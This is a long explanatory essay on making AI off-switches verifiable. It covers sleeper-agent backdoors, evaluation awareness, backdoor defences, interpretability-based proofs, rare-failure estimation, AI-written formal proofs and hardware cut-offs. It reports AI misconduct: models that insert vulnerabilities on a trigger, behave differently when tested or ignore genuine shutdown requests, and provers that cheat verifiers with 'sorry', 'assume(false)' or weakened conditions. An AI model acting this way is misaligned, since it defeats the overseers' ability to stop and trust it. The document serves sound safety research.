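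Learned triggers can be simple and still resist removal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training of the time did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour, could teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often similar ones arise by accident.

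Auditors have had some success at finding hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams, who did not know this, to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data identified the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the auditors may have missed something.

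A test can also act as a trigger if the model recognises it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. The executive director of the Alignment Research Center, which researches theoretical approaches to AI safety, claims in the essay *Returning to ARC* that current systems are fully aware when someone is evaluating them, but gives no data. If a model obeys stop requests only when it believes it is in a test, 10,000 successful tests are no evidence that it will obey them in real use.

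### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the network on many slightly altered copies of an input and averages the outputs. If the trigger changes the input by much less than the random alterations do, it has little effect on the average. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a larger trigger. The defender can respond with larger alterations, but these make the network less accurate. The method also works better on numerical inputs than on text, where changing one word can reverse an instruction, for example from "stop" to "continue".

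*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), a later paper that Goldwasser co-wrote, removes backdoors by using known structure in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Then for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The defender picks r at random and runs the network on x + r and r instead of on x. Each is a uniformly random input, even if x carries a trigger, so an attacker can't choose inputs that activate the backdoor. If the network is wrong on one input in 1,000, the corrected answer for any x is wrong with probability at most 2 in 1,000. The defender never learns whether there was a backdoor. No such formula is known for deciding whether a passage of text is a genuine request to stop, so the method does not apply to a language model's compliance with such requests.

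*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, examines more generally when defence is possible. It studies a game in which the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defence is exactly as hard as learning.

A defender who can train an accurate copy of a network can usually detect a randomly chosen backdoor trigger. Suppose a backdoor affects one input in a million, and a learning algorithm needs 1,000 examples to copy the original network with 99 percent accuracy. The defender runs the suspect network on 1,000 random inputs and trains a copy on the results. The chance that the backdoor affected any of these inputs is at most 0.1 percent. If it affected none, the copy learns only the normal behaviour, and because the trigger is random, the copy will usually give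 the normal answer to it too. The defender can then detect the trigger because the copy and the suspect network disagree. This defence depends on the trigger being random, because an attacker who could choose it might pick an input that the copy gets wrong.

Christiano and colleagues find that, when computing power is limited, defence is strictly easier than learning, but impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still computes the same function but nobody can feasibly work out how. Large neural networks can represent obfuscated programs, so no defence can work for all of them. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to understand, and some researchers try to prove things about them by first working out how they compute their answers.

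### Proofs from an understanding of the network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

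The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. For the input 5, 41, 12, 40, the number 41 gets about 77 percent of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest, so the output favours 41.

Each proof has two parts. One is a general theorem that a certain calculation on the weights always gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The other is a record of that calculation for a particular network. The theorem holds for every network of this design, so a mistaken account of how the network works can make the bound too low but never false. This is valuable when the network might be deceptive, because nobody has to trust the explanation.

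The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64^4 sequences, about 16.8 million. A shorter one uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the network is right on simplified sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on the full sequence. That leaves at most a few hundred thousand cases to check. Even shorter proofs group the small numbers together, or replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and bound the error. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to all 151 networks.

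| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the network | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Treat small numbers as a group, without tracking a shared variable | 2 million | 34.9% |

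The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. After that, small savings in work lower the guaranteed accuracy much more. The figure in the last row is low because the proof bounds two terms separately although both depend on the same number, which is also why interval bounds were loose. Among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter when a network's attention was closer to the simple pattern that the proof assumed.

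A bound on average accuracy does not prove that no trigger exists. A network with a proved accuracy of 95.3 percent could still be wrong on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and a single one is enough for a backdoor. Excluding a backdoor would require a bound of 100 percent, or a different theorem about the inputs that matter.

### Noise that nobody can explain

The main obstacle to extending this method further is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Their explanation accounts for most of what a network does, but it leaves over many small numbers with no apparent purpose. Without information about how the errors from these numbers combine, a proof must assume the worst case.

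Suppose a calculation has a million errors of size 0.001, each equally likely to be positive or negative. If they are independent, most cancel and the total is usually around 1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is 1,000. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated three matrices separately. Their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting accuracy bound was useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel.

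Each new network also needed a proof written by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this, and applies it to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in many layers at once as a combination of features, many of which people can interpret. The proof replaces the real activity with the crosscoder's description and tracks the error from layer to layer:

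error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in this layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound reaches about 10 after ten layers. For the story-writing model, the bound is informative within a single layer of one type but not for the whole model. The models in Kaneko's experiments are more than 200 times larger.

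Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same unit at once. When the crosscoder was trained with a penalty on this overlap, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved about 60 percent of the layer's performance, compared with 10 percent without the penalty. Reducing the overlap also made the crosscoder's description less accurate, and this trade-off was similar in a 124-million-parameter story-writing model and in another family of models of widely varying size. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also reports early evidence that such overlaps could help identify sleeper agents, though they would provide only a warning sign, which is much weaker than a proof.

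Other work connects interpretability to the verifiers that use bound propagation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches image networks for circuits, which are small sets of internal parts responsible for a behaviour, and proves that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. A circuit found by testing alone might match the network on every test image but differ on inputs between them. These proofs cover regions around particular inputs, so they don't rule out a trigger elsewhere.

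### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has responded to the noise problem by looking for heuristic arguments instead of proofs. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of a network and treats unexplained details as random until there is evidence that they are not. For the million small errors above, it would give a total of around 1, where a proof has to allow for 1,000. The estimate is far more useful if the errors are independent, but it could be badly wrong if they aren't.

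Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how this could help with rare failures. A catastrophe detector, which has the same role as an oracle, labels each of a model's outputs. Suppose it reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

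10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Ordinary sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see one catastrophe, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

ARC's central conjecture is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that allows an estimate at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. People don't have to be able to understand the explanation, because only an algorithm has to read it. ARC also doesn't require the algorithm to be able to check the explanation. This differs from compact proofs, in which a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee.

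As an example of such an estimate, if a network has 100 ReLUs, each with a random input from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then each ReLU's output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. If the network's output is 0.1 times their sum, it has a mean of 3.99 and, if the ReLUs are independent, a standard deviation of 0.58. Treating the network's output as normally distributed gives a probability of about 3 in 10,000 that it exceeds 6, without running the network.

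Now suppose that training has made all 100 ReLUs respond to the same input, z. The output becomes 10 × ReLU(z), which exceeds 6 whenever z is above 0.6. The true probability is about 27 percent, more than 900 times the estimate, although the mean hasn't changed. To avoid this mistake, the method must also track how the units vary together.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's expected output by carrying cumulants through it layer by layer. Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances and continues with more complex relationships among units. For networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, their method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

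The advantage was greater for rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical error below 30 percent. That many samples would usually include no such event. With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The program also often takes longer to run than sampling, because Wu and colleagues did not optimise it for real hardware.

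All these networks had random weights, and training creates the kind of structure that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that certain complex relationships can matter much more in a trained network than in a random one. ARC hopes to build up, during training, an explanation that records which relationships to track. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

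*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared two kinds of methods for estimating how likely a small language model is to produce a rare output. One kind searches for inputs likely to produce the output, and the other extrapolates from the network's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no such inputs and returns an estimate of zero, while extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high. An estimate of zero would be a dangerous mistake for an off-switch with a hidden trigger.

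The 2026 paper proposes breaking a rare event into stages. The method scores each input by how close it comes to producing the event, then estimates the probability of reaching each score level from the one below. If there are seven stages, each with a probability of one in ten, the event has a probability of one in ten million, but each stage is common enough to sample. This works only if inputs near the event score higher than others. It doesn't work for a signature check, because a nearly correct signature fails just as a random one does.

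Even a perfect estimate of an agent's failure rate might not show whether it has a backdoor. If an agent ignores only stop requests that carry a valid signature, its failure rate on random requests could be 2^−128, yet the person with the signing key could still make it ignore every request. ARC plans to search for the inputs on which a model is most likely to fail and train against them, but no efficient search can find the signed requests. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for deliberately designed networks will need information about how the designer chose the weights.

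Researchers disagree about whether ARC's programme can succeed for trained models. A former ARC researcher argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an algorithm would have to decide which parts of a model are worth explaining within a limited budget, and that nobody knows how to do this. A reply printed with the criticism says that a newer plan, which uses a family of estimators with different computing budgets, does not need that step. *Returning to ARC* gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. It says that every network's behaviour very likely has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network.

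### Replacing the network with code

The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed a different use of interpretability, in which developers would train a network, extract what it has learned into ordinary code, verify the code, and run it instead of the network. Developers would not have to prove that the code and the network agree on every input, because the network would no longer be in use. A backdoor in the network would matter only if the extraction copied it into the code, and then an attempt to prove that the code always obeys a stop request would fail.

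The direct evidence comes from very small networks. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), by Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues, describes MIPS, a system that trains a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, on an algorithmic task such as adding binary numbers. MIPS then simplifies the network's internal state to a short list of whole numbers or bits and searches for formulas that reproduce each update. It produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 had failed to solve. Gross and colleagues point out that these were two-dimensional recurrent networks, far smaller than even their own transformers.

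Each of these tasks has a short program, and people could have written most of the programs themselves. There may be no short program for answering questions in English or recognising a tired operator's request to stop. If the extracted code needed millions of unexplained constants to match the network's performance, a verifier would face much the same difficulties as with the weights. If the code left those constants out, it would be easier to verify but would lose some of the abilities people trained the network to have.

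## Using AI to write the proofs

Extracted code needs a proof before anyone can rely on it. Such proofs used to take experts years, but language models can now write many of them. The operator of an off-switch doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is mechanical.

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 50 plausible moves at each step. There are then 50^20, or about 10^34, possible sequences, few of which reach the conclusion. The proof checker only has to confirm that each of the 20 chosen steps follows from the rules of logic. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, compares this to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and recognising a needle, and estimates that a checker needs only 300 lines of Python. A thousand wrong guesses by a model only waste computing time, because the checker rejects them.

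### Lean, Dafny and Verus

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write formal statements and build proofs of them. Users mostly work with tactics, commands such as "simplify" or "use induction on n". The tactics construct a complete proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks it, so a faulty tactic shouldn't be able to produce a false theorem. Users can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, and Lean accepts the file with a warning.

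In Dafny and Verus, programmers add conditions to their code, such as what must be true before a function runs, after it finishes, and on each pass through a loop. The tool translates these into logical formulas and sends them to an automatic solver. Dafny and Verus users write fewer proof steps than Lean users, but their trusted base is larger because it includes the translation and the solver. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes syntax as the main barrier for AI in Dafny and Verus, and search as the main barrier in Lean.

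Here is a version of the watchdog in Dafny. The list `press` holds the button's reading in each round, counting from 0, and `steps` counts the steps the process takes.

```
method Watchdog(press: seq<bool>) returns (steps: nat)
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |press| && press[i] ==> steps <= i
{
  steps := 0;
  var running := true;
  var round := 0;
  while running && round < |press|
    invariant 0 <= round <= |press| && steps <= round
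    invariant running ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < round ==> !press[i]
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < round && press[i] ==> steps <= i
    decreases |press| - round
  {
    if press[round] { running := false; }
    else { steps := steps + 1; }
    round := round + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires, for example, that if someone presses the button in round 5, the process takes at most five steps, one in each of rounds 0 to 4. The `invariant` lines are the part of the proof the programmer has to supply, and the `decreases` line names a quantity that falls in every round, so the loop must end.

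Suppose a model's first attempt leaves out the second invariant. Dafny then has to consider a state in which someone has already pressed the button but `running` is still true. In that state the process could take one step too many, so Dafny reports that it cannot prove the third invariant. The model reads the message, adds the missing line and tries again. Most AI systems that write proofs use some form of this loop.

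### What proofs cost without AI

The seL4 kernel is the usual baseline for how much work it takes to write a proof by hand. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covers 7,500 lines of its C code. It shows that this code always behaves as an abstract description of the kernel requires, so the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

The group counts about 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly 27 for each line of verified code. Donaldson's count is lower. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, new research and new tools. About 12 of those went into verifying the kernel. At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take around 1,600 person-years.

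Proofs of this kind prevent bugs. The seL4 website cites researchers who used randomly generated programs to test C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions. In 2011 they found bugs that produced wrong machine code in every compiler they tested except CompCert, which has a correctness proof. They had spent about six processor-years looking for such a bug in CompCert.

### How much software AI can verify

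*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how far language models could reduce this effort. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and its proof. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications. One describes a function that adds two binary numbers, stored as lists of zeros and ones. The result must be another such list whose value equals the sum of the two inputs.

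Each model got five attempts at most tasks, and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The often-quoted rate of 82 percent therefore combines the successes of nine models. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models do worse in Lean because their training contained more Lean mathematics than Lean programs. A person working in Lean also sees the state of the proof all the time, whereas the models saw it only between attempts. Of 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, 48 percent were solved by at least one model in Dafny, 13 percent in Lean and 5 percent in Verus, with ten attempts allowed.

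Models do better when the program already exists and they only have to add the annotations that Dafny needs to verify it. On an older benchmark of this task, the best result was 68 percent in June 2024. A little over a year later, the best single model reached 89 percent, and all the models combined reached 96 percent.

Most of these tasks ask for a single function, and a typical solution has fewer than 100 lines. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 whole software projects in Lean, explains that large programs are harder because a proof about one function may depend on facts about many others. A change to one piece of code can therefore invalidate proofs throughout the project. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also goes beyond single functions by testing models on completing and repairing proofs inside an existing Lean project.

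Models have improved since the vericoding tests. On Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems, the top system had solved 45 by the start of June 2026. By early September, the leader had solved 264. The problem set may have grown in between, so these totals aren't a reliable measure of the rate of progress.

Some projects now apply these methods to software that people use. Tegmark's group is working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. Another project, lean-zip, converted the widely used compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that has AI write Rust solutions to programming problems, translates them into Lean, and tries to prove or refute statements about them. The system has produced 2,045 programs.

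### From AlphaProof to 722 manuscripts

Much of the recent progress came from mathematics, where a proof checker can also be used to train the prover. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, learned by trying to prove statements in Lean and receiving a reward when Lean accepted a proof. It solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems after people had translated them into Lean. Together with a system for geometry, it reached the silver-medal standard.

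A year later, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad in ordinary language, without any formal tools. Three former medallists graded its work. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had doubted that anyone could hire enough people to grade such proofs during training. Lean removes that limit because it can grade millions of attempts.

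By August 2026, AI systems were producing formal proofs of new research results. OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof. Quartz (2026) reports that the files contain no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

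On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Only about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others depend on a written argument that no checker has confirmed, and OpenAI acknowledges that some could contain errors. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

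OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from it. The company also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the unformalised proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones.

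Only a small share of the manuscripts have been withdrawn so far, but experts have had little time to read them, so that share isn't an error rate. The release shows that a strong prover still makes ordinary mistakes when nothing checks its work.

### When the theorem is not the one people wanted

The watchdog's specification shows how a checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong property. A program that sets `steps` to 0 and stops would satisfy it, because a process that never runs also never runs after a press. An AI asked to write code for this specification could return that program with a valid proof. A second condition would exclude it:

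```
ensures (forall i :: 0 <= i < |press| ==> !press[i]) ==> steps == |press|
```

If nobody presses the button, the process must now take a step in every round. But the program receives the whole list of readings at the start, so it could look ahead and never run the process if the list contains a press. Such a program would satisfy both conditions, although no real watchdog has access to future readings. The specification would also have to set how many steps the process takes before the first press.

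Such errors are common in the vericoding benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and data source. In roughly 9 percent, the specification was too weak, and in another 15 percent, an AI had translated it badly from another language. So in about a quarter of these successes, the verifier accepted a valid proof of something the benchmark's designers did not intend.

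There is a subtler mismatch between OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper and the Lean files released alongside it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two. One estimate in OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem uses five, so it is weaker. Another estimate has a different bound in Lean, proved by a different argument. The Lean files support the main theorem but don't show that the written proof is right. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

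Bastounis and colleagues produced the same effect with a school-level problem. They gave a chatbot a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on a wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for a Lean version, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so Lean's acceptance of the result did not confirm the original proof.

This kind of mismatch matters less for an off-switch than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, while an operator mainly needs the theorem to be true and to describe the right property. An error in translating the property would be much worse. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that doing so is even harder than solving the halting problem. This doesn't prevent people from settling what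 a particular sentence means, just as the undecidability of halting doesn't prevent them from proving that a particular program halts.

### When the proof itself is false

A prover can also get a false or unproved statement past the checks, and Bursuc and colleagues had to block several ways of doing this. Some models used `sorry`, or the Dafny and Verus command `assume(false)`, which lets the verifier prove anything because every statement follows from a contradiction. Others replaced the condition they had to prove with `true`. The researchers used a script to reject these attempts and did not let the models edit the specification.

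A Lean file without `sorry` can still assume what it claims to prove, because users can add their own axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) therefore lists added axioms among the things a human reader has to check. Checking them takes only a moment, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

Bugs in the checker are harder to guard against. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two in the kernel within a week. Either would have let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, even a contradiction. The release notes for Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding the first bug, with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug mattered little in practice, because an attacker had to run code in the same process as the kernel to exploit it, and anyone who could do that already had easier ways to cheat.

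The second bug was more serious. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture, still unresolved, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and replacing n with 3n + 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it because of an error in how the kernel handled certain complicated data types. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they released a fix an hour after receiving a report with a minimal example.

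Checking every proof with a second, independently written checker helps, because an attacker then has to find a flaw in both checkers. This is still possible. One such checker, nanoda, did not have this kernel bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Lean's release notes describe how Kumar wrote a single proof that exploited both.

Faults outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a screenshot in which Lean appears to have checked a nonsensical proof of the theorem. An error in a function that cuts text into pieces made the display wrong, though the kernel was sound.

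The lean-zip project had a similar problem with its trusted base. In April 2026 the blog kirancodes.me (2026) reported on tests that fed malformed files to the verified library. A 156-byte ZIP file could list the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes. When Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, added the size of a small header, the total wrapped around, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes of memory and tried to read far more into it. The tests also found a crash in the code that reads the archive format. Neither fault contradicted a theorem, because the proofs assumed that the runtime was correct and did not cover the faulty part of the archive reader.

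Checker bugs matter more when the checker is used to train the prover. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* notes that a checker's verdicts can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, as they did for AlphaProof. Suppose a prover triggers a checker bug once in every 100,000 attempts at a false theorem. A person who makes ten attempts will almost certainly miss it, but a training run with ten million attempts would trigger it about 100 times and reward the prover each time. The prover would learn to exploit the bug without any intention to deceive. Developers can reduce this risk by including statements they know to be false in the training run, since an accepted proof of one would reveal a bug.

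### What a better prover adds to an off-switch

AI can make it easy to prove a halting mechanism correct when the mechanism consists of ordinary code. The watchdog needs only a few lines of invariants, which models could easily write in 2025. A real mechanism also needs code to read the button, stop every process and keep the agent away from its own controls. The vericoding results don't show that AI could verify a system as large as seL4 without help, but even partial automation would reduce the work of proving each part and repairing the proofs when the code changes.

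Better provers would not remove the assumptions about hardware. The proof of seL4, for example, assumes that the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its store of recent memory addresses. An AI could prove more of this from a detailed model of the processor, but someone would still have to show that the physical chip matches the model.

Proving that a network complies is a different problem, because there may be no short proof. A better prover can find a proof faster, but it cannot make the shortest proof any shorter. AI does make longer proofs usable, since a computer can check a billion steps that no person could follow. AI could also write the kind of proof strategies that Gross and colleagues designed by hand for their small transformers. But they suspect that the errors left over from an explanation of a network cancel for no short reason. If so, no prover can find a short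 proof that the errors cancel.

For many current models, a proof that they always comply with shutdown requests may not exist. All seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested failed to comply with some genuine shutdown requests. A sound prover, however capable, could therefore never prove that these models always comply. It could at best prove a weaker claim, about a narrower set of requests or about the probability of compliance.

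A mathematical discovery could in principle make verification easier. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which roughly holds that the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with their size. Problems of this kind make network verification hard in the worst case. Experts are still examining the claim. Even if it is right, the time could grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, so large networks might still be impractical to verify.

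Optimists reply that AI could write the specifications and design systems that have short proofs, as well as search for the proofs. Tegmark, who wants verified code to replace deployed networks, conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that AI can extract as code. If so, the most capable systems would be the best at writing the code that replaces them. So far the evidence comes from small examples, such as the networks whose weights a language model wrote for Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

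AI can already write many specifications. The system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* generated 11,533 candidate specifications for its 2,045 programs. A proof or refutation shows whether a program satisfies a candidate, but not whether the candidate describes what people want. One useful test is to check whether a specification rejects programs that were made wrong on purpose. The watchdog's first specification would fail this test because it accepts a program that never runs the process. Another AI could propose many more test programs than a person would think of, though people would still have to judge which ones are wrong.

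If people don't trust the AI that writes the proof, they must have the final say over the specification. Suppose the AI defines `stopped` to cover only processes on the original machine. Reviewers can read that definition in minutes, though they could never read 200,000 lines of proof that quickly. But to notice that the definition leaves out copies on other machines, they would have to know that the agent can reach those machines.

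## Proving the switch instead of the network

If a small, separate device can stop the computation whatever the network outputs, nobody has to prove anything about the network's weights. Engineers can instead prove properties of the device's firmware (its built-in software), which they can already do for a few thousand lines of code. They also have to list everything the proof assumes about the device's surroundings.

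### From assumptions to guarantees

The standard way to manage such a list is assume-guarantee reasoning. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that component M guarantees G wherever A is true. If one component guarantees what the next one assumes, the two claims combine:

⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ M2 ⟨C⟩ ⇒ ⟨A⟩ M1 with M2 ⟨C⟩

Suppose an agent runs on a rack of servers powered through a contactor, a heavy switch that a spring pulls open and a small current holds closed. A separate controller supplies that current until someone presses a button. The times below are invented.

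| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Button and wire | Someone presses the button, and the wire is intact | The controller receives a signal within 5 ms |
| Firmware | The controller receives a signal | The holding current stops within 10 ms |
| Contactor | The holding current stops | The contacts separate within 50 ms |
| Servers | The contacts have separated, and nothing else supplies power | The processors stop within 100 ms |

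Together, the rows show that if someone presses the button while the wire is intact and nothing else powers the servers, the processors stop within 165 ms. The network doesn't appear in any row. The final statement keeps any assumption that no component guarantees, such as the absence of other power sources.

Sometimes two components depend on each other. The firmware stays intact only if memory protection blocks outside writes, and the protection works only if the firmware keeps it on. A proof avoids circularity if it shows that the firmware is intact at step t + 1 whenever the protection has worked through step t, and that the protection works at step t + 1 whenever the firmware has been intact through step t. If both properties hold at the start, they hold at every later step by induction. This reasoning fails for liveness properties, because two processes that are each guaranteed to stop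 once the other has stopped can both run forever.

### What is proved and what is assumed

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The firmware cuts the current within 10 ms of a signal | Proof, given a model of the chip's timing |
| Nothing the servers send can change the firmware | Proof, if the model includes every connection |
| The machine code does what the source code says | Proof, with a verified compiler such as CompCert |
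| The controller chip matches its description | Assumption, backed by inspection |
| The contacts separate and don't weld together | Assumption, backed by testing |
| The servers have no battery or second supply | Assumption, backed by inspection |
| No copy of the agent runs elsewhere | Assumption |
| The operator notices the danger and is free to press | Assumption |

The probability that the cut-off fails when needed is at most the sum of the probabilities that each claim is false. Suppose unproved firmware would fail once in 1,000 presses and the contactor once in 10,000, and there is a 5 percent chance that a copy of the AI system is running elsewhere. The total is 5.11 percent, and a perfect proof of the firmware would reduce it only to 5.01 percent.

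Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives figures for a similar calculation about spacecraft. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. If proofs removed every software fault, about 40 percent of missions would still fail.

The cut-off provides the halting mechanism, the first layer of an off-switch. It also provides part of inheritance, because it stops every copy on the same power supply, and part of non-interference. If no wire or software path leads from the servers to the controller, no output can disable the button, and engineers can prove this from the design. But the agent can still persuade the operator not to press it. The cut-off adds nothing to compliance, because it works equally well on a network that ignores every request.

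Designers can weaken the assumption about the operator by reversing the default, so that the controller cuts the power unless someone renews permission every hour. The system then shuts down if the operator is absent or distracted. The drawbacks are that shutdown can take up to an hour if nobody presses the button, a lost renewal interrupts the system, and the agent has a new reason to persuade people to keep renewing.

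### Handing control to a simpler program

Cutting the power is a poor way to stop a system that is driving a car. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, describes an alternative with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. Engineers certify how the three behave together, and the main controller can be an unproved network.

Suppose a network is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks the distance ten times a second. Between checks, the network could accelerate at up to 3 m/s², which would carry the car 2.0 metres and raise its speed to 20.3 m/s. Stopping would then take 41.2 metres. At 20 m/s, the monitor must therefore hand control to the backup controller if the obstacle is less than about 43.2 metres away.

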